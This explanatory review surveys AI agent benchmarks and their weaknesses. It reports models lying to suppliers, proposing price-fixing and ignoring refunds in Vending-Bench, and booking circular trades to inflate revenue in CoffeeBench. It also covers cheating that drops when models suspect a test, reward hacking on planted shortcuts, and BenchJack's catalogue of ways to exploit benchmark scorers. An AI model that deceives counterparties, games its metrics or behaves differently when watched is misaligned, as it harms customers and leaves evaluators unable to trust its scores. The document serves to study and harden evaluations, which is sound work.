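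Vending-Bench scored agents by net worth, which counted unsold stock at the price the agent had paid for it, so agents got credit for goods they might never sell. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 over five runs, while a person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844.05. In its best run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage. Only one of the ten runs by the two best models ended with more cash than it started with.

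Vending-Bench 2 drops that credit and makes the business harder to run. Suppliers may overcharge or use bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries can arrive late, and customers can demand refunds at any time. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email, pay and trade with each other, but each has its own score.

### How the leading models made their money

Andon Labs reports that the best models get good prices, either by negotiating persistently with suppliers or by finding cheaper ones. If a drink sells for $2.00, cutting its wholesale price from $1.00 to $0.60 raises the profit per drink by 40%. According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer and ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It had also bought from competitors, and it placed only one more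 order with the supplier.

Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for sodas and had asked for a price of $1.00, which the supplier had refused. It told a new supplier that the current one charged $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

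Claude Opus 5 set a Vending-Bench 2 record in July 2026 with an average of $11,182. Opus 4.7 had averaged $10,937, so the lead is well within the ±$2,094 margin that Andon Labs gives for Opus 5's average. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) links the $11,182 to invented supplier quotes, broken truces with rivals and ignored refund requests. The figure comes from solo runs, not the competitive version as the article says, so the broken truces can't have contributed to it.

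The Arena balances were lower. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3 in the July round. Sol finished ahead of Opus 5 even though it paid $655 in refunds over six Arena games, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. If both totals cover the same games and the two models received similar complaints, ignoring customers saved Opus 5 about $108 a game, or 1.5% of its balance.

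Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. But Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game in which Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost all the models $1.50, then cut its own price to $2.14. Suppose three machines share 90 customers a day equally. At $2.15, each makes a daily profit of $19.50. If one cuts its price to $2.14 and attracts every customer, it makes $57.60 a day until the others respond.

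The number of broken truces is a poor measure of harm, because breaking a price-fixing agreement usually lowers prices for customers. Proposing the agreement is more serious, especially if the agent plans to cheat its partners. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its Arena games, even though it had recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US competition law.

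Newer results show that a model can earn more without lying. GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and its average of $15,515 was 39% above Opus 5's. Opus 5.5 averaged only $9,235 and lied to suppliers, although it rejected collusion all of the about thirty times it considered it.

Comparing models doesn't show how much lying adds to profit, because the models differ in many other ways. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, another Andon Labs post, reports that Opus 4.8 deceived less than Opus 4.7 and also earned less. Andon Labs suspects that it earned less because of memory. Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, so the harness had to compress its history more than twice as often. It earned more at a lower setting, though still less than Opus 4.7.

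### Skill, exploit or evidence about the model

The instructions support treating the lies as competent play. They tell the agent that its job is to maximise its bank balance and that it will be judged on nothing else. The suppliers may try to cheat the agent, so the test already involves deception, and human buyers sometimes bluff about competing offers. An agent that refused to bluff might be a worse negotiator by the test's standard. But the instructions don't tell the agent that it may lie, and a human manager wouldn't normally take the same profit target as permission to forge quotes.

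The lack of penalties is a reason to treat the same conduct as an exploit. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and tokens by ignoring refund emails because there was no clear penalty. Agents in the Arena could report misconduct to management, but every report received the same automatic reply and nothing happened. The original sales formula doesn't account for how the agent treated earlier customers. A real customer could leave a bad review or ask the bank to reverse the payment, and a real supplier could ask to see the competing quote.

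The right description also depends on what the test is for. Andon Labs presents Vending-Bench 2 as a measure of whether a model can manage a business over a long period. For that purpose, profit from lies that a real supplier would have checked overstates the model's ability. But Backlund and Petersson also wanted to measure how well models acquire capital, because many scenarios of dangerous AI require it. A test for that purpose should detect a model's ability to raise money by deceiving people.

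A model's lies may be informative even if its balance isn't. All the models played under the same rules but only some lied, so the missing penalties can't fully explain the lying. Andon Labs also found that models differed in the Arena, where Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three to start price collusion. This is evidence about how a model behaves when it can profit from misconduct without punishment. Whether it would behave the same way in a real company depends partly on whether it believed the suppliers and customers were real.

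### Testing whether the lies made the profit

Testers could measure how much an agent gained from a lie by replaying the negotiation from just before it. For example, they could restart Opus 5.5's soda negotiation a hundred times with the false quote and a hundred times with a polite request for a discount. If the supplier settled at an average of $1.00 after the lie and $1.10 after the honest request, the lie saved 10 cents per soda. Comparing the $1.00 price with the original $1.35 would overstate the saving as 35 cents.

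Testers could also add enforcement, for example by having suppliers verify quotes and banks reverse payments when customers don't get a refund they are owed. If the model then stopped lying, the drop in its balance would show roughly how much of its profit had depended on the missing penalties. If it kept lying even at a loss, it would be doing so out of habit rather than as a calculated response to the rules.

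The timing of an agent's lies would also help show whether it weighs the consequences or lies out of habit. Vending-Bench 2 ends on a known date, so a supplier's trust is worth less in the last weeks than in the first. An agent that weighs the consequences should therefore lie more often towards the end, while a steady rate would suggest habit. Andon Labs' published examples come from days 6, 200 and 303, which are too few to show a pattern.

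### Does the agent think the suppliers are real?

Claude Fable 5.2 often suspected that it was being tested. 新智元 describes it treating a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts. Its low balance may therefore reflect suspicion as much as poor business sense.

Awareness of being tested can also change whether a model cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the experiment tentative, and it didn't involve running a business.

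A similar experiment on Vending-Bench would need at least two versions of the extra line. Telling the agent that the suppliers are simulated might make it lie more, because nobody would be harmed, while telling it that the test measures its behaviour might make it lie less. If neither line changed its behaviour, the lies would be better evidence of how it would act in a real business.

Developers don't yet report this effect clearly. In 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company's safety report gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed.

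Real businesses would remove the doubt, but they are harder to use as a test. In Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench, three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money over that period. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so an agent that spent nothing would have won. The rules also required easy refunds, which prevented the disputed conduct.

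### CoffeeBench and its two targets

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori et al., 2026) is better for studying enforcement because its designers ran it with and without an accounting rule. It simulates a coffee supply chain with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. Language models run all six firms, which start with $7,000 each and can trade with anyone. In the main test, the evaluated model runs one roaster for 90 days, Claude Sonnet 5.5 runs the other five firms, and the score is the roaster's net income.

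Sonnet 5.5 earned the most as the evaluated model, averaging $15,925 over three runs, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $14,369. A rule-based script earned $3,163, and a roaster that did nothing lost $2,806. Three of the eight models scored below the script, but the script's results varied so much between runs that only the two leaders clearly beat it. Sonnet's lead came partly from buying green coffee at about $4 a kilogram, while other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues describe this lead as largely a transfer from the farmers rather than new wealth, but they found no misconduct in these runs.

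Sugiura and colleagues then tested the roasters under pressure to meet financial targets. In one 30-day experiment, they told the agent that it had to reach $20,000 in revenue, that it would be replaced if it didn't, and that profit was irrelevant. In another, the target was $8,000 of net income. Both targets were higher than what any model had earned in 30 days without a target. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and the researchers varied the model running its rival.

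When Astra ran both roasters under the revenue target, they made a circular trade. Each sold the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and booked $30,000 of revenue from a single sale. Payment was due after 90 days, so neither had to pay before the test ended.

### Why sales rise while wealth does not

Suppose two firms each own a sack of coffee that cost $10 and is still worth $10. They sell their sacks to each other for $1,000 on credit. The table shows either firm's books. In the last column, an accounting rule called revaluation reduces the value of unsold stock to the market price.

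| | Before the swap | After the swap | After revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of the sack sold | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Write-down of stock | $0 | $0 | $990 |
| Net income | $0 | $990 | $0 |
| Stock on the books | $10 | $1,000 | $10 |
| Owed by the other firm | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Owed to the other firm | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Each firm still has one sack worth $10, and the debts cancel, yet revenue has risen by $1,000. Net income has also risen, because each firm counts its sale as income immediately but doesn't count the cost of the sack it bought until it sells it or writes it off. Revaluing the sacks removes the false profit but not the false revenue.

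Astra exploited the same gap under the net-income target. With revaluation switched off, its two roasters sold each other one kilogram of green coffee at $12,000, about 1,700 times its cost, and each recorded almost $12,000 in profit. One of them then turned down real orders from both retailers, because filling them would have required it to roast the overpriced kilogram and record its cost.

The table below shows how many runs out of three had a circular trade at an inflated price. Sugiura and colleagues count a price as inflated if it is more than 1.5 times the reservation price, the most a consumer would pay.

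| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Net-income target, no revaluation | Net-income target, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet 5.5 refused every time, saying the revenue would have no economic substance. With the other three rivals, revaluation reduced net-income runs with inflated trades from six of nine to one of nine. Chance would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty. The agents seem to have responded mainly to what the accounting rules rewarded.

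Revaluation didn't stop agents from gaming the benchmark. It takes the market price from recent sales to retailers, ignores circular trades, and uses a fixed ceiling price if there are no such sales. Near the end of the run, the two Astra agents stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers, then sold it to each other at the highest price the rule allowed. Each booked a profit, and the coffee's value was not written down. Counting only trades at inflated prices can miss this strategy.

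Adding one sentence to the prompt that either warned of an audit or prohibited fraud also stopped the inflated trades. The agents then pursued the target by other means, such as selling coffee below cost. Sugiura and colleagues call this legitimate, but it also raises revenue without creating wealth. A firm that buys coffee for $10 and sells it for $8 gains $8 of revenue and loses $2.

These experiments don't invalidate CoffeeBench's main score, which uses net income with revaluation. The designers set a revenue target to see whether agents would inflate their revenue. A further check would add up the income of all six firms, cancel their trades with each other and value stock at its original cost. Apart from interest, money enters this economy only when consumers buy coffee. In the two-sack example, the firms report a combined profit of $1,980 before revaluation, although no consumer has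 paid anything.

### Reputation, warrants and the end of the game

Reputation might also limit deception. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated online market. Each seller chooses whether to make a good or a poor product and how to advertise it. Buyers see the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, but learn the true quality only after paying.

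In one version of the market, a seller can also attach a warrant, which is a deposit that the seller loses if a buyer successfully challenges a false claim. For each product sold,

seller's profit = price for advertised quality − cost of true quality − deposit, if lost

Suppose a product advertised as good sells for $10 and costs $6 to make well or $2 to make badly. An honest seller earns $4, and a liar earns $8. If the liar has posted a $9 deposit as a warrant and the buyer challenges the claim, the liar loses $1 overall. But warrants are optional, so they work only if buyers avoid products without them or expect those products to be poor.

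Reputation deters dishonesty less as the game nears its end, because ratings take time to appear. In a 20-round game with a three-round delay, no buyer sees the ratings given in the last three rounds. A seller who plans ahead could be honest through round 17, then sell poor products as good ones. Lei and colleagues cite research showing a similar pattern among eBay sellers, whose negative feedback rises by 44% before they leave the site.

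Lei and colleagues found that language-model sellers exploited weaknesses in a reputation system without being told to. They also found that warrants reduced deception and changed how the sellers reasoned. All the agents used GPT-4o, an old model, so newer ones may behave differently. The result supports the view that missing enforcement contributes to deception in simulated markets, but it doesn't show how much of any Vending-Bench balance came from deception.

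### Why a random agent can't settle these cases

A random agent can't lie about a price because it doesn't know the true one. In TruthMarketTwin, it would misdescribe its products as often in the first round as in the last, so its average profit can't measure what a seller would gain by earning buyers' trust and then betraying it. To measure that gain, a tester could compare a script that is always honest with one that starts lying when ratings can no longer hurt it.

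Random agents might still expose CoffeeBench's accounting flaw by chance. If both roasters picked prices of up to $1,000 a kilogram and accepted offers by coin flip, they would soon book enormous revenue. Unless the benchmark revalued their stock, they would also report large profits until the overpriced stock spoiled or one of them resold it. But this wouldn't show whether a language model would propose such a trade, or whether Sonnet 5.5 would refuse it. An honest rival would also usually reject the random agent's inflated offers.

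In Vending-Bench, a more useful script could send suppliers the same order with a randomly chosen false competing quote each time and record their final price. If lower quotes consistently led to lower prices, that would show that the simulated suppliers reward unverified claims. Scripts with and without false quotes could then serve as anchor policies, and the difference between their balances would show how much money the false quotes earn over a year.

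### A known maximum and an estimated one

EconEvals' pricing task has a known maximum, which makes some flaws easier to detect. Suppose a shop buys a drink for $1 and sells 10 × (3 − price) of them a day. Its daily profit is

profit = 10 × (price − 1) × (3 − price)

The best price is $2, which earns $10 a day. An agent that repeatedly averages $12 must be profiting from something other than price, most likely a flaw. An agent can also profit from a flaw and still score below the maximum. For example, charging $2.50 earns only $7.50 a day, so a flaw that added $2 a day would bring the total to $9.50.

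Vending-Bench has no such maximum, even though its designers know the sales formula, because nobody knows how low a price the language model simulating a supplier can be persuaded to accept. If the agent in the example negotiates the drink's cost down to 60 cents, the best selling price falls to $1.80 and the maximum profit rises to $14.40 a day.

The estimate of about $63,000 that Epoch AI cites for a strong human strategy can't fill this gap. A model with a higher balance could have just played better than that strategy. A model could also use exploits and still finish below the estimate, since GPT-6 Astra's balance of $15,515 could double and still be less than half of $63,000. Andon Labs could calculate an upper limit by giving each product a hidden minimum wholesale price that no argument could change. Lies could still help an agent reach that price, but any balance above the limit would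 reveal a flaw.

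## Do-nothing agents and automated exploit searches in other agent benchmarks

Coding, web and customer-service benchmarks usually score agents by completed tasks instead of money. An agent that typed at random would almost never complete a task, so the usual unskilled baseline is an agent that does nothing or sends an empty answer. On one popular benchmark, such an agent outscored an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

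### Doing nothing on τ-bench

τ-bench tests customer-service agents. A language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up in a database and changes bookings or orders within the company's rules. At the end, the scorer compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. In some tasks, it also checks that the agent's messages contain a required piece of text.

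Some tasks are intentionally impossible. For example, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the booking and refuse. The agent passes if the database is unchanged, so an agent that never replies also passes.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran a do-nothing agent on τ-bench. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for the GPT-4o agent, and 6% of the retail tasks. Another agent, which output all the data, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks because its messages included the required text in a few more tasks.

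The GPT-4o agent's low score does not show that it had no skill. The do-nothing agent passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks and fails 31. Suppose a model passes nine of the 19 and nine of the 31. It scores 36%, below the do-nothing agent's 38%, even though it completed nine tasks that require action. It fell behind because it failed ten tasks that the do-nothing agent passes, for example by changing bookings it should have left alone. Reporting the two groups separately would show both results.

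*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that each additional deviation in an action that changes the database reduced the odds of success on the airline tasks by up to 92%. An agent that does nothing can't make this kind of mistake.

A do-nothing agent looks even better when the score measures consistency. τ-bench can report how often an agent passes a task on all of several attempts, and the do-nothing agent scores 38% regardless of the number of attempts. A model with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would pass four in a row 6% of the time.

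The scorer otherwise works well. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes replaying successful runs through it. An unaltered run received full marks, while a run with one wrong database change or a wrong required answer received zero. But an empty run passed five of the 115 retail tasks, a flaw that a tester who only altered successful runs would have missed.

### What later versions fixed

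UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the code page for Zhu and colleagues' study, announces a patch to τ-bench that stops a do-nothing agent from scoring as high as 38%. The problem persists in τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested 146 of τ²-bench's airline and banking tasks, and a do-nothing run received full marks on 23, all in the airline set. If that set still has 50 tasks, a do-nothing agent would score 46% on it, more than on τ-bench.

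Other corrections may have contributed to this. The project's page, *tau2 bench*, lists more than 75 task fixes based on the work of Cuadron and colleagues. Some removed incorrect expected actions. If a fix removes a task's only expected database change, the scorer counts doing nothing as correct.

*When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that the March 2026 release kept the old database and text checks for airline tasks. For 112 retail tasks, the release added a language model that judges statements about the conversation, but only 40 of those tasks contain any statements to judge.

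Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page offers another remedy, a 26-task version that leaves out 24 airline tasks with known problems such as wrong answer keys. This version may still include tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, since the answer keys for those tasks can be correct. A more direct fix would be to require evidence that the agent looked up the booking and explained the refusal.

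A scorer can also wrongly pass agents that act but make a mistake. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found 33 τ²-bench tasks in which a do-nothing run failed but a run with one step missing or one value slightly wrong could pass. On average, the scorer rejected only 53% of these faulty runs.

Empty replies can also raise a score when a benchmark excludes them from the average. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) reports that τ-bench treats empty replies and malformed tool calls as technical faults, retries them up to three times and then excludes the attempt. A model that answers 40 of 100 requests, gets 36 right and sends nothing for the rest would score 90% instead of 36%.

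Alibaba's small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3% on the airline tasks under this rule, but only 28.7% when Yano and colleagues counted such attempts as failures. A baseline that sent only empty replies would not have exposed the flaw, because it would have left no attempts to average.

### The same check on other benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist and applied it to ten benchmarks. They checked whether an agent needs the skill being tested to complete a task, and whether a passing score means that it completed the task. Seven benchmarks had problems with the first criterion and seven with the second.

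In WebArena, which tests web browsing, a language-model judge accepted an empty reply when the right answer was "N/A". In the coding benchmark SWE-Lancer, agents could alter the tests that graded them and score 100% without solving anything. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, used too narrow a range of test inputs and overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

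Other faults lowered scores. In the Chrome section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of the 46 tasks had broken because outside websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points. A search for suspiciously high scores would not have found these broken tasks, just as it would not have found StoreBench's refund bugs.

Under the checklist, developers should also report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. A score of zero is only weak evidence that a benchmark can't be exploited. In SWE-bench Verified, agents try to fix bugs in real software, and their fixes are tested. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried empty submissions on 140 of its tasks, and all of them failed on the 138 tasks where repeated tests gave consistent results. But an automated auditor found a way to get a near-perfect score without fixing any bugs.

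### BenchJack's automated audits

The auditor is BenchJack, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* It directs a coding agent through three stages:

1. The agent installs the benchmark, reads its code and maps where the scorer handles anything that the tested model can influence.
2. It searches for eight classes of flaw, with help from programs that detect risky code patterns, and records each flaw's location and severity.
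3. It builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, then revises it to pass more tasks.

The exploit is not allowed to solve the tasks. It can use only the information and actions available to a model during a normal test, although BenchJack has the advantage of studying the benchmark's code beforehand.

| Class of flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent can affect the scoring |
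| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Remote code execution | The scorer runs code or input that the agent controls |
| Judge manipulation | Text in an answer can sway a language-model judge |
| Weak string matching | The scorer accepts text that merely resembles the right answer |
| Gaps in the evaluation logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task |
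| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer relies on results that the agent could have changed |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires |

τ-bench's do-nothing problem is a gap in the evaluation logic. A do-nothing agent can find such a gap if inaction leads to a pass, but most of the other classes involve something the agent has to do.

Wang, Li and colleagues used BenchJack to audit ten benchmarks for coding, web browsing, computer use and other agent skills, each with 17 to 5,030 tasks. It produced a working exploit for every benchmark and near-perfect scores on nine. On the tenth, AgentBench, which contains different kinds of tasks, the exploit worked on fewer than 90% of tasks.

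BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws, but this count is a poor measure of how exploitable the benchmarks are. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one flaw that affects every task can be enough for a perfect score. Isolation failures and trust in untrusted output were each among the main flaws in four of the ten benchmarks.

The count of flaws is also less certain than the exploit rates, because Wang, Li and colleagues report 219 flaws but only ten working exploits. Such counts can shrink when the flaws are checked. An automated auditor built by Zhang, Bai and colleagues reported 723 flaws in the scoring programs of another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, but only 158 survived review by a second agent that tried to refute them. The researchers could run examples for 70 and confirmed 36, while most of the rest were inconclusive.

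### How far patching helped

Wang, Li and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. The original exploits almost stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones when it audited the patched versions. The exploit rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Replaying old exploits, as StoreBench's exploiter does, would therefore have made the patches look much more effective than they were.

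The patches worked best on benchmarks that already separated the agent from the scorer. If both run in the same process, the agent can still reach the scorer by another route after a patch blocks one, so fixing this requires a redesign.

The researchers repeated the cycle of patching and auditing on the four benchmarks that had responded best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds, fewer than 10% of tasks were exploitable on each, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any in WebArena or OSWorld. A different auditor might still find exploits in those two, and the results may not carry over to the other six benchmarks.

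A patched scorer must still accept correct work, since a scorer that rejected everything would also have an exploit rate of zero. Zhang, Bai and colleagues check that the reference solution passes and an empty run fails. They also test slightly wrong solutions and, on τ²-bench, correct solutions that differ from the reference in harmless ways.

### Agents that can cheat and agents that do

BenchJack shows that a benchmark can be exploited, but not how often a model would exploit it while trying to complete the tasks. Three studies examine how agents behave, and the exploit rates they report differ widely because they selected tasks and runs differently.

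Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, planted a shortcut in each of three kinds of machine-learning task. Agents had to build a program that made predictions from a table of numbers and maximise its score on a public test set. The shortcut raised that score but didn't work on a hidden test set:

- In the entity-overlap tasks, rows from the same source, such as one user, appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could look up a source's typical answer instead of predicting it.
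- In the near-duplicate tasks, the training data contained near-copies of the public test rows with the same answers.
- In the no-signal tasks, every answer was a coin flip. As with random-walk prices, no honest method could do better than chance.

The study ran seven agents about 180 times each, and two language models judged whether each final program relied on the shortcut. On average, they classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking, which means gaining score without doing the intended task.

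This average depends heavily on which tasks are included. The rate was 82.5% for entity overlap, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for no-signal tasks. Without the no-signal tasks, the overall rate would have been 77.5%.

In half the runs, the prompt warned against leakage, duplicates and similar shortcuts. The warning reduced the rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3. The 54.0% is stronger evidence of misconduct, because an unwarned agent, told only to maximise a public score, could reasonably think any pattern in the data was fair to use. Still, most agents mentioned the shortcut or questioned the method in a large majority of the runs that both judges classified as reward hacking.

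A low rate can also mean that an agent did little work, and an agent that did nothing would have had a rate of 0%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, but it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the other 79 runs, its rate was 46.8%.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found much lower exploit rates on longer tasks, such as searching logs or building a data pipeline. Each task had an honest solution but also offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or reading files meant for the grader. The study counted exploits by applying fixed rules to the logs of 13 models, so the count didn't depend on a judge's opinion. A manual check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms.

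Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 shares R1-Zero's original training but has had much less reinforcement learning, and its rate was 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

Thaman also hardened the environment, for example by removing the agent's access to the grader's files. This reduced the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points without lowering task success. The relative reduction was 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The warning in BAITBENCH produced a similar reduction in percentage points, but a relative reduction of only about 10%. The two remedies can't be compared directly because the tasks and models were different. Hardening is also more difficult when the shortcut is in the data itself, because the tester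 has to find and remove the overlapping rows.

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) selected 456 runs for people to review from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, and 69% of the 456 contained at least one exploit. The collection is useful for testing detectors, but it doesn't show how common exploits are, because it deliberately includes exploits that researchers had prompted agents to produce. If the roughly 315 runs with exploits were the only ones among the 31,000, the rate would be about 1%.

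| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| BenchJack | Tasks that a purpose-built exploit could pass | Near 100% on nine of ten benchmarks |
| BAITBENCH | Runs that relied on a planted shortcut, according to two judges | 57.1% |
| Reward Hacking Benchmark | Exploits that fixed rules found in the logs | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model |
| BenchShield | Runs with an exploit in a selected collection | 69% |

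Before a run, the BenchShield tool traces how an agent could influence its own score. During the run, it records evidence from the software that runs the test, such as which files reached the scorer. It then reports that the agent used a flaw in the benchmark, that a flaw was merely present, or that the evidence was insufficient.

An agent that cheats can earn the same score as one that solves the task honestly. In one task, agents had to work out which records in a telecom company's data belonged together. One agent did this from the data provided and another copied leaked answers, but both received full marks. BenchShield identified exploits with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for a detector that used only the run's transcript, which can omit facts such as which files the scorer used.

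### Opponents trained for profit

Fixed baselines can also make an agent look stronger than it is. In *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026), language models played four economic games: bargaining, an auction, a trade between a buyer and a seller, and paying for a shared project. Each target model first played against an ordinary language-model opponent. The researchers then optimised that opponent to earn as much as possible from the same target.

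The optimisation changed only the opponent's instructions. A program wrote variations of them, tried each in several games, kept the most profitable and repeated the process. This resembles the hill climbing in StoreBench, except that the program searched for weaknesses in another player. It received no list of known attacks and no feedback except profit.

In the bargaining game, two players divide 100 points. If they agree, each player gains their share minus 30, so together they can gain 40. If they don't agree, both get zero. The table shows the opponent's average gain over 20 games before and after optimisation. The last column is 40 minus the optimised opponent's gain, which is the most the target can have gained on average.

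| Target model | Opponent before | Opponent after | Target after, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.50 | 65.00 | −25.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.00 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.50 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.00 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.40 | −2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.10 | 0.90 |

Every target appeared to bargain well against the ordinary opponent, which took only about half of the 40 points. Against the optimised opponents, five of the six targets lost money on average, though they could have avoided any loss by refusing to agree. GPT-OSS-120B gave up an average of 95 of the 100 points. The optimised opponents had discovered tactics such as probing for information, opening with extreme offers and making false commitments.

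These losses come from weaknesses in the agents, not flaws in the games. The games scored players as the designers intended, and the opponent gained points because the target accepted bad deals. This is exploitability in the game-theoretic sense, and a search can only give a lower bound on it because a better opponent might exist. In the bargaining game, an opponent can gain at most 70 points, so the 65 it took from GPT-OSS-120B were close to the maximum.

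A random opponent would have been an even weaker test, since it can't learn which claims a target believes. The same problem affects any benchmark where agents trade or negotiate with fixed opponents. A high profit shows that the agent does well against those opponents, but a real counterparty could adapt to it and keep using whatever worked.

Wang, Politi and colleagues also turned the successful attacks into short rules and added them to the targets' prompts. Most of those attacks then failed, and the targets earned much more. Blocking known exploits can leave others open, as BenchJack's second audits showed, so a stricter test would optimise a new opponent against each target after adding the rules.
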